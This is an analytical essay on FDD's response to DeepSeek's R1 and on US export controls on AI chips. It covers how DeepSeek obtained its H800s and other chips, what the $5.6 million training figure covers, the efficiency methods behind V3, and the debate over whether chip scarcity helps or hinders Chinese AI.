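# Craig Singleton on DeepSeek and what it means for export controls

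## What Singleton and FDD said about DeepSeek

Craig Singleton is a senior fellow at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute that works on national security and foreign policy, and directs its China Program. Singleton earlier worked on China and North Korea as a US diplomat, according to *Countering Threats Posed by the Chinese Communist Party to U.S. National Security* (2025), the record of a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing at which Singleton testified. The China Program favours strict export controls, the US rules that forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a government licence for it. The controls discussed here cover the chips used to train and run AI models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model reportedly built with far fewer of those chips than its American rivals used. Ten days later FDD published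 a brief that called for tighter controls.

### DeepSeek and the chip rules

DeepSeek began in 2023 as a side project of Liang Wenfeng, whose hedge fund, High-Flyer, was using AI to make trading decisions, according to Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. The company released a model called V2 in May 2024, V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. V3 is a general-purpose language model of the kind behind a chatbot. R1, built on V3, is a reasoning model, which generates a long stretch of working before its answer. This helps most with mathematics and code. The Stanford article puts V3 level with OpenAI's GPT-4o and R1 level with OpenAI's o1. Gregory Allen directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington institute. His *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (March 2025) similarly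 judges DeepSeek's models broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024.

By then the US had been restricting exports of AI chips to China for more than two years. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued its first broad rule on these chips on 7 October 2022. The rule set thresholds for a chip's total processing power and its interconnect speed, or how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's leading chips, the A100 of 2020 and the H100 of 2022, exceeded both thresholds, so Nvidia could no longer sell them in China. A chip that exceeded only one remained legal. Officials knew this but assumed Nvidia would need several years to design one.

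Allen explained in *DeepSeek*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, that Nvidia builds its chips with electrical fuses that let it switch off a defective part after manufacture. The company blew fuses on A100s to slow their links, left their processing power alone, and sold them in China as the A800. The H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, required minor re-engineering. Former officials told Allen that people in the government understood the problem by December 2022, but BIS did not change the thresholds and bar both chips until October 2023. For about a year, Chinese companies could legally buy chips that came close to the best in the world. Nvidia then made a weaker chip, the H20, to fit the new rule.

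### The brief of 30 January 2025

FDD responded to R1 with a short policy brief, *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’* (2025), signed by Jack Burnham, a research analyst at FDD. Singleton's name appears only in the author note at the end, as head of the China Program. The brief can reasonably be treated as a position the program was willing to publish, but it is not a statement by Singleton and should not be quoted as one.

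The title comes from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who compared R1 with the first Soviet satellite. According to the subtitle, R1 "reportedly" surpasses the leading US models. Burnham writes more cautiously that, by DeepSeek's own account, R1 compares favourably with Western models on key tests. Allen's comparison with the American models of mid-2024 is closer to Burnham's text than to the subtitle.

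DeepSeek released R1 in Donald Trump's first week in office. Burnham wrote that this "appears to be a calculated move" to shake confidence in American AI and raise doubts about export controls. He gave no evidence other than the timing.

R1 came out closer to the inauguration than Burnham suggested. It appeared the same day, and Rinehart (2025), in *AI's Emerging Paradox*, put the release just hours before the ceremony. Like Burnham, Allen saw politics in the release, and CSIS's newsletter *The Evening* quoted Allen as saying that the innovation was real but that "the timing of the release is political in nature." Allen's explanation was that China badly wants, as a matter of foreign policy, to show that the controls are futile or counterproductive.

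A motive and a date leave several questions open, including who planned the timing. Burnham named nobody in that sentence. Allen's remark points to the Chinese state, but R1 came from a hedge fund's subsidiary, so the claim needs some link between officials in Beijing and DeepSeek's release schedule. Neither Burnham nor Allen offered one. CSIS reported that Liang attended a meeting with Xi Jinping on 17 February, but that was four weeks after the release, and by then any government would have wanted Liang to attend.

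There are also more ordinary explanations for the timing. R1 came about a month after V3, and companies usually want to publish a model soon after finishing it. The Lunar New Year fell on 29 January, which gave any Chinese company a reason to release before the holiday.

The order of events also fits the theory poorly. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) attributed the fall in technology shares and the debate over controls to R1's low price and DeepSeek's claim to have trained a model for $5.6 million. If DeepSeek had planned to embarrass the controls on inauguration day, it would have had good reason to hold that claim back, but it published the claim with V3 in December. Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17 percent on 27 January, a week after R1's release, and Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock* found that delay hard to reconcile with the idea that R1 caused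 the fall. The delay doesn't rule out a plan, since the plan could have misfired. But Allen later explained the public excitement without mentioning the date, saying that people who used free chatbots had never before seen a model's reasoning laid out and were curious about a model from China.

So the date makes a political motive possible. Showing that the motive decided the date would take something like a message from an official, or a sign that DeepSeek had R1 ready earlier and waited. Burnham's "appears" is about right for the evidence, but "calculated" is too strong. The motive also matters less than it seems to, because even if DeepSeek timed the release to discredit the controls, we couldn't tell from the timing whether it discredited them fairly.

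The brief's figures on chips and money concern V3, which Burnham introduced as "a cousin of R1". Burnham cited DeepSeek's report that it trained V3 on a cluster of roughly 2,000 Nvidia chips, where Western companies used tens of thousands for similar models. Burnham also compared DeepSeek's reported cost of $5.6 million with reports of nearly $1 billion for comparable Western models, but warned that the true cost may be higher, because independent researchers thought the figure left out "generalized training" before the model learned particular tasks. According to Stanford FSI, the figure includes that general stage but excludes earlier research and experiments, so Burnham's warning is sound, but the reason given for it is wrong.

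Burnham also noted that DeepSeek's model refuses questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre, that the company collects users' keystrokes, and that Chinese law gives Beijing access to data. None of the brief's recommendations deals with these complaints about the product.

### From DeepSeek's success to tighter controls

Burnham asked the Trump administration to finalise the Framework for AI Diffusion, a Biden administration rule of 13 January 2025 that capped exports of AI chips to most countries. The brief calls the Framework "proposed", but BIS had issued it as an interim final rule, according to CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), a podcast from the same day. An agency can put such a rule into force and revise it after public comment, so the Framework could still be finalised. Burnham also wanted Congress to regulate outbound American investment in Chinese technology companies.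 To support large AI projects, Burnham asked for more domestic energy production and a sturdier electrical grid.

On its face, the brief's account of DeepSeek seems to undercut the case for these measures. The US tightened its controls repeatedly, and a Chinese company then matched American models with a fraction of the chips. A reader could easily conclude that the controls do not work, or that chips matter less than Washington thought. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published the day before, similarly concluded that the controls may be speeding up China's progress by pushing Chinese engineers to get more out of limited computing power.

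The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), published the same day as Burnham's brief, called it shortsighted to treat DeepSeek's efficiency as proof that the controls are futile. In CSIS's March report, Allen saw some merit in the charge that the controls had failed to restrain China's AI sector, but rejected the further claim that top models no longer need huge numbers of advanced chips. Burnham's brief makes neither argument. It reports DeepSeek's success, describes the existing controls, and recommends more of them.

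The brief's argument needs a premise that it never states or defends, which is that large amounts of computing power will still decide who leads in AI. The premise is a respectable one, and Burnham must have believed it, because the brief calls for more energy and models that cost $5.6 million would not require rebuilding the electrical grid. The claim that Beijing timed R1 to discredit the controls gives the argument less support. If the claim is true, the controls may well hurt, since nobody bothers to discredit a harmless rule. But that would not show that they hold back Chinese AI enough to justify them, and the timing claim is the weakest one in the brief.

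The brief also does not explain where DeepSeek got its chips. Burnham wrote only of "Nvidia computer chips" and did not mention that DeepSeek reported using H800s, which Nvidia had designed to satisfy the 2022 rule. Burnham did not allege that DeepSeek had smuggled chips or stockpiled them before a ban. The closest the brief comes to discussing DeepSeek's supply is a general description of the Framework, whose cap was meant to stop China from getting American chips through third countries or renting them through cloud computing.

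This omission matters because the right remedy depends on how DeepSeek got its computing power. BIS needs inspectors and investigators to stop smuggling. If DeepSeek bought its chips legally because the thresholds were too generous, the remedy was to tighten them, which BIS had already done in October 2023. A cap on exports to third countries helps if Chinese companies get their computing power there, but Burnham offered no evidence that DeepSeek had. The proposed ban on American investment might be good policy for other reasons, but it is hard to see how it would have stopped R1. DeepSeek was a subsidiary of High-Flyer, and Liang said in 2023 that the fund had ample research budgets to support it.

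### What Singleton said in public

Singleton testified before the House Committee on Homeland Security on 5 March 2025, five weeks after the brief. His written statement, FDD's *Countering Threats Posed by the Chinese Communist Party to U.S. National Security* (2025), credits Burnham as a contributor. It does not mention DeepSeek or the Framework for AI Diffusion.

Singleton's subject was Chinese technology inside the United States. Singleton argued that Chinese companies and hackers first penetrate American networks, then build up dependencies that Beijing could exploit in a crisis, and meanwhile earn money that pays for military modernisation. Most of the recommendations concern batteries, biotechnology, surveillance cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. In a table of ten strategic technologies, drawn from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, China leads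 in seven. The US leads in the other three, including natural language processing, the field to which DeepSeek's models belong. The table covers 2019 to 2023, so it predates V3 and R1, but Singleton presented it six weeks after R1's release without commenting on either model.

The statement does contain a premise that would support chip controls. Singleton argued that Xi's strategy has a glaring weakness, because it "hinges on sustained access to U.S. capital markets and advanced technology". Singleton also asked Congress to pass measures that include "Enhanced Export Control Enforcement". That phrase appears in the heading of a recommendation whose text deals with investment screening and sanctions. Singleton did not specify what better enforcement would involve or which goods it would cover.

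Under the heading "Close Export and Transshipment Loopholes", Singleton also recommended that five government departments work together against "problematic Chinese technologies" that travel through third countries. This could be mistaken for a response to the DeepSeek affair, because smugglers also use transshipment to get Nvidia chips into China. But the recommendation is about Chinese products and is not evidence of Singleton's views on chip smuggling.

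Singleton was more specific at the hearing. Asked about the telecommunications company Huawei, Singleton called for stronger export controls, "particularly through acts like the ENFORCE Act", to cut Huawei off from advanced semiconductors and AI equipment. The ENFORCE Act was a bill by Representative Michael McCaul, who described it as a ban on selling China military-grade AI technology. This was Singleton's clearest support that day for tighter AI chip controls, and it concerned Huawei rather than DeepSeek. In other answers, Singleton backed outbound investment screening and more investment in energy, which also appear in Burnham's brief, but did not link either to DeepSeek.

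McCaul raised DeepSeek at the hearing and complained that Nvidia had already sold chips to China in 2022, before controls could stop it. He then asked the witnesses for a quick yes or no on blocking sales of military-grade AI technology. House Committee on Homeland Security records show that two of them, Michael Pillsbury and Rush Doshi, said "yes", and McCaul then declared that everyone agreed. The transcript has no reply from Singleton at that point.

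The committee's chairman, Mark Green, later sent Singleton written questions that cited DeepSeek's recent advances. He asked what cybersecurity risks would follow if China's technology strategy succeeded, and how the US could protect itself. Singleton had not answered by the time the committee published the record. The China entry in FDD's monthly *Trump Administration Foreign Policy Tracker* (2025) of 10 February reports an order to the Commerce Department to address loopholes in export controls, but does not mention DeepSeek. No direct remark by Singleton on DeepSeek has turned up in the press either, though he may have made one on a podcast or social media.

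## Where DeepSeek's chips came from

FDD's brief left open how DeepSeek got its computing power. It could have done so in four ways, each of which points to a different fault in the export controls. If DeepSeek relied on A100s that its parent bought before October 2022, the US acted too late. If it relied on H800s bought legally over the following year, BIS wrote its rule badly. If it relied heavily on H20s, the corrected rule of October 2023 was still too loose. If it relied on chips bought illegally, BIS failed to enforce its rules.

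### A100s from before the rules

High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent, was buying chips in bulk long before the US restricted them. Liang said in 2023 that the fund had gone from one chip to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. CSIS, citing the Financial Times, reports that by mid-2022 the fund had more than 10,000 A100s and had spent over 1.2 billion yuan (about $180 million) on two data centres. Only four other companies in China, all major technology companies, had that many A100s.

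There is good evidence that DeepSeek had these A100s. NSDPI's *Deepseek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) traces the figure of 10,000 to a 2024 engineering paper on the cluster that housed them. In September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers wrote in a supplement to their *Nature* article on R1 that they had used A100s to prepare experiments with a smaller model. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* called this the company's first acknowledgement that it owned any A100s, but the 2024 paper had already described them.

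Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) measures chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. At its conversion rate, DeepSeek's 10,000 A100s equal about 3,150 H100-equivalents, which is more raw computing power than DeepSeek reports using to train V3. But DeepSeek trained V3 partly in an 8-bit number format that the A100's hardware does not support, and it says it used A100s for preparatory work on R1. So the A100s let DeepSeek experiment and gave it years of practice at running a large cluster, but they did not produce the models that alarmed Washington.

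### The H800 gap

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the company trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s and used 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). That much work would take the cluster about 57 days. Most of the computation for training R1 was done on the same chips, because V3 was R1's pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text, as Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* explains. CTV News reports that the stage that turned V3 into R1 took 80 hours on 512 H800s, which is about 41,000 GPU-hours, or 1.5 percent of V3's total.

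Nvidia had made the H800 comply with the 2022 rule by slowing its links to other chips while keeping its processing power, which suited AI companies well. Training a large model means splitting the work among many chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results. Slower links make the chips wait longer, but good programmers can hide much of the wait by scheduling the exchanges while the chips are calculating. They can't make up for missing processing power in the same way. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies* says the H800 did lose the high-precision arithmetic known as FP64. That arithmetic matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for training language models.

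Liang has said that the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times the computing power for the same result. CSIS attributes this to using H800s instead of H100s. If that is right, DeepSeek avoided most of the extra computing when it trained V3, since it reported overlapping communication between chips with calculation almost completely.

The correction took a year, and officials' initial mistake explains only the first two months. They had expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a much slower chip from 2017, but former officials say the government understood the problem by December 2022. The other ten months are harder to explain. BIS may have spent some of that time writing thresholds, which also had to catch comparable chips from Nvidia's competitors, but this is a guess. The former officials' account shows that the administration let the sales continue after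 it knew about them. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion of sales to China in the year to October 2023, though the figure includes chips that few customers used for AI.

DeepSeek itself is the source of the claim that it trained V3 on H800s, and it had a reason to lie, since admitting that it used H100s would mean confessing to a breach of US law. Still, its account has some support. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson's observation that many of DeepSeek's techniques are ideal for chips with slow links. A company with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to put so much work into those techniques.

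A finished model also carries evidence of the chips used to train it. Training starts from random numbers, whose pattern depends partly on the chip that generates them, and traces of that pattern survive in the model. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published by Unemployment Labs in November 2026, used these traces to identify the hardware behind models that anyone can download. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their chips. V3 matched Hopper, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100 and H800, but the method cannot tell those two apart. The study also estimated from V3's size and training data that the run needed 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 DeepSeek reported. This makes it unlikely that DeepSeek hid a vastly larger cluster, although the estimate relies on DeepSeek's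 own figure for the amount of training data.

A third piece of evidence adds very little support. In January 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), which investigates the Chinese Communist Party, published a letter from its chairman, John Moolenaar, about records it had obtained from Nvidia. He quoted one that reads "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". That sentence and a phrase he quoted about "co-design" both appear word for word in DeepSeek's technical report, so Nvidia's staff had probably copied them. The records do show that Nvidia's engineers gave DeepSeek technical help in 2024. Nellis (2026) reported in *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* that DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment. Nvidia replied that China's military did not need American chips, but did not address where DeepSeek's chips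 came from.

None of this evidence shows when the H800s were bought, which determines whether the purchase was legal. For that we depend mostly on Nvidia. In January 2025, according to The Standard's *Nvidia says DeepSeek advances prove need for more of its chips*, the company described the computing power behind DeepSeek's work as "fully export control compliant". In June it told Reuters, as Tom's Hardware reported, that "DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". Nvidia sold the chips, so it isn't a neutral source. But CSIS found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, and buyers had little reason to get H800s any other way while they were openly sold.

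### H20s and the estimate of 50,000 chips

The 2,048 H800s were the cluster for one training run, and DeepSeek certainly owned more chips than that. The best-known estimate of the total comes from the semiconductor consultancy SemiAnalysis, where Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, published it the day after FDD's brief. They put the combined stock of High-Flyer and DeepSeek at about 50,000 Hopper chips. CSIS gives the breakdown:

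| Chip | Estimated number | Legal status in China |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | Never legal |
| H800 | 10,000 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Legal when V3 and R1 came out |

Another 10,000 chips were A100s, from the generation before Hopper. SemiAnalysis estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion. According to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed*, the chips are spread across several sites and High-Flyer also uses them for financial modelling, so DeepSeek could not have devoted all of them to language models.

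SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous industry sources, and NSDPI called reports of 50,000 Hopper purchases unsubstantiated. SemiAnalysis's figures are round, so they are probably rough estimates. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, claimed that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, but by SemiAnalysis's estimate, four fifths of the Hopper chips were models that Nvidia had designed to be legal in China.

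The H20s are the largest group, but they are hard to connect to the training of V3 or R1. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote that DeepSeek's new model "made extensive use" of the H20, and cited a blog post by the researcher Lennart Heim. But DeepSeek reported using H800s for both training runs. The H20 calculates much more slowly than the H800 but is well suited to running a finished model, so DeepSeek may have bought H20s mainly for that.

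The H20 mattered a great deal to China as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the US required a licence in April 2025. These imports support the charge that the 2023 rule was too loose on China's AI industry, but they have little bearing on how DeepSeek trained these two models.

### What officials alleged

The first official statement about DeepSeek's chips in this sequence was a letter that Moolenaar and the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, sent to the national security adviser on 29 January 2025. They wrote that DeepSeek had used H800s and H20s, which export controls did not cover when Nvidia designed them, and blamed slow updates to the rules. They did not accuse the company of smuggling. They asked for controls on the H20 and, to address smuggling in general, strict licensing of exports to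 countries such as Singapore, which accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue although most of the chips went elsewhere.

The committee's report of April 2025 went further, describing growing evidence that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies were working to import banned chips. It said that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips "currently restricted" from export. The word "currently" matters because A100s and H800s, though restricted by 2025, had been legal to buy earlier. The report took its numbers from SemiAnalysis and added no independent count, and on those numbers only the 10,000 H100s had never been legal. The committee also linked DeepSeek to a case in Singapore in which prosecutors had charged three people with fraud. The news story behind that passage attributed the case's connection with Nvidia chips to the media.

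In June 2025 a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to get round the export controls. The official declined to say whether the attempt had succeeded, the Taipei Times reported, although any H100s inside China had almost certainly got there by evading the controls. The access may have included chips in foreign data centres, which the official said DeepSeek was also seeking to use remotely. Epoch AI notes that US rules generally permit such arrangements. But three other unnamed sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s obtained after the ban, though far fewer than Wang's 50,000. DeepSeek did not answer questions about its chips, and Nvidia gave the denial already quoted.

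Later allegations are more serious, but they concern later models. In December 2025, The Information reported from unnamed sources that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). In February, Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reported that a senior Trump administration official had said the same of a model due for release. The official said the chips were in Inner Mongolia but would not explain how the government knew. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond.

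Unemployment Labs has since supplied the technical evidence that those accounts lacked. It found that both versions of DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, match Blackwell chips, and it confirmed the match for the smaller version on physical hardware. This is strong evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells, but it does not show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. It is also weak evidence about V3, whose traces match the older generation. At most, it makes it easier to believe that DeepSeek was generally willing to use restricted chips.

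### Smuggling to China as a whole

Whether or not DeepSeek obtained chips illegally, other people were smuggling them into China on a large scale. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had entered the country illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total computing power. Its 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first used indictments and news investigations, which together describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents as diverted or missing. After adjusting for false allegations, chips that never arrived, and undetected smuggling, it got a median of 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each might handle, then added an allowance for purchases that bypass those sellers, which gave 700,000. Epoch AI ran each calculation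 many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. It gave the first estimate more weight, but the combined median was still close to the second, because averaging two distributions with long upper tails pushes the median up.

The least certain input is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumed about 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, basing this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. That is reasonable, but chip smuggling may be much easier or harder to detect than either.

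Even a precise national total for smuggled chips would be of little use in working out where the chips for V3 and R1 came from. Epoch AI estimates that most of the smuggling took place in 2025, and by the start of that year DeepSeek had already trained V3 and was about to release R1. Its median estimate for 2024 alone is 159,000 H100-equivalents. The V3 cluster equals about 1.3 percent of that, so the national figure would look much the same whether DeepSeek bought all of the cluster's chips illegally or none of them. Most of the parties identified in the smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists are sellers and middlemen, and DeepSeek is not identified as the buyer in any of them.

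CSIS's industry sources said that large-scale H100 smuggling was under way by early 2024, months before V3 came out. Their account contradicts the defence that no sizeable black market existed in time to supply DeepSeek.

### Which fault fits V3 and R1

For these two models, the evidence best supports the charge that BIS wrote the 2022 rule badly and then took too long to correct it. DeepSeek named the H800 as its training chip, its engineering suits a chip with the H800's weakness, and the later forensic work is consistent with its account. If BIS had changed the thresholds in December 2022, Chinese companies would have had about two months to buy such chips instead of a year.

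Poor enforcement may well have contributed too. If Reuters' three sources are right, DeepSeek probably had some H100s, and it might have used them for experiments or undisclosed work. CSIS mentions Chinese press reports that DeepSeek trained R1 on them. But nobody has published a document that ties an illegally obtained chip to either model, and CSIS judged that a company could train a model like V3 entirely on H800s, so better enforcement of the H100 ban probably would not have stopped V3. This assessment would change if records showed that DeepSeek acquired its 2,048 H800s after October 2023, because those chips would then be evidence of smuggling.

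## What DeepSeek's efficiency shows about limits on chips

DeepSeek's H800s show that the first chip rule had a loophole. But the small number of those chips the company seemed to need, and the price of $5.6 million, are what alarmed investors and officials. If a Chinese company can match American models for so little, limits on chips might not achieve much, however well BIS writes them.

### What the $5.6 million covers

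DeepSeek calculated the $5.576 million figure by multiplying 2.788 million H800 chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 2.664 million hours for pre-training, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for the fine-tuning that turns it into a usable chatbot. Pre-training took 3.7 days per trillion tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads), so V3's 14.8 trillion tokens took about 55 of the run's 57 days.

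DeepSeek used its own cluster, so it did not pay this sum to anyone. The $2 is its assumption about what an H800 would cost to rent. The figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, salaries, and the cost of running the model for users. It also leaves out the training of a separate reasoning model in the R1 series, which supplied examples for the fine-tuning.

In September 2026 three US agencies claimed that the $5.6 million also excludes the cost of data DeepSeek obtained by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). The agencies say DeepSeek's distillation campaigns began in late 2024. V3's pre-training data ended in July of that year, so the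 campaigns probably came too late to contribute much to it, though they could have helped with fine-tuning and with later models. CSIS noted that DeepSeek's early models often introduced themselves as ChatGPT, which suggests that some output from American models got into their training data, either deliberately or through text scraped from the web.

The number of chip-hours itself is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied a general formula for training costs to V3's size and data and got about 2.5 million hours. V3's low training cost is therefore consistent with how costs scale for other models.

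FDD's brief compared the $5.6 million with reports of nearly $1 billion for comparable Western models, almost 180 times as much. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $50 million to $100 million. The brief's Western figure is about ten times the top of that range, so it may well include the experiments and hardware that DeepSeek left out. If so, it would be fairer to compare it with a DeepSeek total that also includes them. SemiAnalysis put the servers of DeepSeek and its parent alone at about $1.6 billion.

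V3 was 9 to 18 times cheaper than the estimate for GPT-4, but OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 21 months before V3. RAND estimates that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result roughly every eight months, or by a factor of about six over 21 months. DeepSeek was therefore ahead of the trend by a factor of 1.5 to 3. This rough calculation slightly understates DeepSeek's gain, because V3 is a better model than the original GPT-4.

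The cost of R1 is easy to misread in the same way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in the version that accompanied the *Nature* article of September 2025, gives a total of 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000 at the same rent of $2 an hour. About two thirds of that went on R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner that learned by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Most of the rest went on R1 itself. R1 was built on V3, and including V3 brings the cost of training R1 from scratch to about $5.9 million, again excluding the experiments.

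### How V3 saved computing power

The largest saving came from using only part of the network at a time. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, but uses only 37 billion of them to process any one token. Most layers contain 256 small sub-networks called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. This takes roughly an eighteenth of the arithmetic of a conventional network the same size. The method fails if the router sends most tokens to a few experts and the rest go untrained. DeepSeek prevented this by lowering the router's scores for overloaded experts after every training step and raising them for underused ones.

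DeepSeek also used less precise numbers. Developers commonly train large models with 16-bit numbers, but V3's heaviest calculations used 8-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed and saves memory. However, 8-bit numbers cause larger rounding errors, and their range is so narrow that one unusually large value can push all the others towards zero. To limit these errors, DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, added up results at higher precision, and kept the most sensitive parts of the network in the older formats. In tests on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the error with 16-bit numbers.

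The third method dealt with the H800's slow links. The experts are spread across different chips, and each token's data has to travel to the experts it needs. Without this method, V3's chips would have spent about as much time exchanging data as calculating. DeepSeek scheduled the work so that data from one batch travels while the chip works on another. It also limited each token to no more than four servers, because the links between servers carry less than a third as much data as the links inside one. DeepSeek had to reserve 20 of the 132 processing units on every chip to manage this traffic.

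### Did scarcity help or hurt?

Brookings argued in January 2025 that the controls produced methods like these. Engineers with plenty of chips can solve a problem by adding more of them, so they have little reason to use them efficiently. Chinese engineers could not do this, and they found efficiencies that American engineers had not looked for. When China eventually makes its own advanced chips, the argument goes, it will have both the hardware and the methods.

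The work on slow links supports this well, because the US rule made the links slow. The other two methods support it less, because they save money on any chip. CSIS pointed out that High-Flyer, like many trading firms, was obsessed with computing efficiency before the controls existed, and that every leading AI company was pursuing it too. American companies had already discovered some of DeepSeek's techniques and kept them private.

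RAND's main reply was that a company can use an efficient method either to reproduce an existing model with fewer chips or to build a better model with the chips it has. DeepSeek published its methods in detail, so American companies with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips could apply them on a far larger scale. RAND added that companies find efficient methods by running experiments, and scarcity limits how many they can run. It also argued that if scarcity drove innovation, poorly equipped startups would lead the field. That argument proves less than it seems to, because scarcity could lead engineers to better methods and still set them back overall.

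DeepSeek's founder, Liang, seems to have thought that limits on chips held the company back. CSIS quotes him as saying in July 2024 that money had never been the problem, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." He isn't a neutral source, since anyone who buys chips has a reason to complain about a ban on them. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, notes that leaders at Alibaba and Tencent have also named access to chips as a major constraint. DeepSeek's service also suffered outages when users rushed to it after R1's release. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought a shortage of chips was a far more likely cause.

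RAND wrote that if BIS had barred the H800 promptly, DeepSeek would have had to train on H20s, which calculate 6.7 times more slowly than the H100. At that ratio, training V3 on 2,048 chips would have taken just over a year instead of 57 days, and finishing in 57 days would have required nearly 14,000 chips. SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek and High-Flyer had 30,000 H20s. So the stricter rule would have made V3 slower or more expensive to train, but probably not impossible.

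Suppose country A has a million chips, country B has 100,000, and training a certain model takes 200,000 chips for a year. Only A can train it within a year. Then someone publishes a method that makes training five times as efficient, and both countries adopt it. The same model now needs only 40,000 chips, so B can train it with 60,000 to spare. But A's chips can now do the work that five million did before, and B's can do the work that 500,000 did. A still has ten times B's capacity and can train models that B cannot.

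Brookings focused on the model B can now train, while RAND and CSIS focused on the ten-to-one ratio. Both are right about the example. Controls can preserve a lead without preventing a rival from reaching a given capability, and the dispute depends partly on which of these the controls are meant to do. A published efficiency gain does little harm if the aim is to keep American models ahead. But if the aim is to keep China from ever having, say, a model that can find serious flaws in software, controls can only delay that, and each efficiency gain shortens the delay.

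The example assumes that both sides get the new method. If only B had it, A's advantage would fall from tenfold to twofold. That would be the best case for Brookings, but it requires Chinese companies to keep their methods secret, and DeepSeek published its methods.

### The evidence from 2026

By most estimates the United States still leads, but only by months. Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told Congress, citing Epoch AI, that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The Hoover Institution's *America and China*, from November 2026, puts the lead at six to nine months. The lead can look smaller when measured by scores. Osmonbekov cites a Stanford report from earlier in the year that had Anthropic's best model only 2.7 percent ahead of DeepSeek's. That small gap is compatible with a lag of several months, since a few months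 is enough time to gain a few points.

These figures can't show what the controls achieved, because the controls have been in force for the whole period since 2023. We don't know how large the gap would have been if China had been free to buy H100s.

The gap in computing power is much wider. The US has about seven times China's capacity according to the Hoover article, and nine times according to Parrack (2026) in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used Huawei's chip sales and satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has a capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But it is also about forty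 times the raw processing power of the cluster that trained V3, so China could still train many models like V3 despite being far behind in chips.

Chinese developers are closer behind than a seven-to-one disadvantage in chips would suggest. If both countries' stocks of chips stayed fixed and methods improved at RAND's rate, the smaller side would need almost two years to reach the larger side's present level. Estimates of the actual lag are less than half that. Chinese engineers' efficient use of chips may explain some of the difference, as Brookings would expect. Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese companies had found a way to do one of a language model's main calculations with much less computing power, because they had less of it available. But distillation would shorten the lag too, and American companies use much of their computing capacity to serve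 customers. Nobody has convincingly separated these effects.

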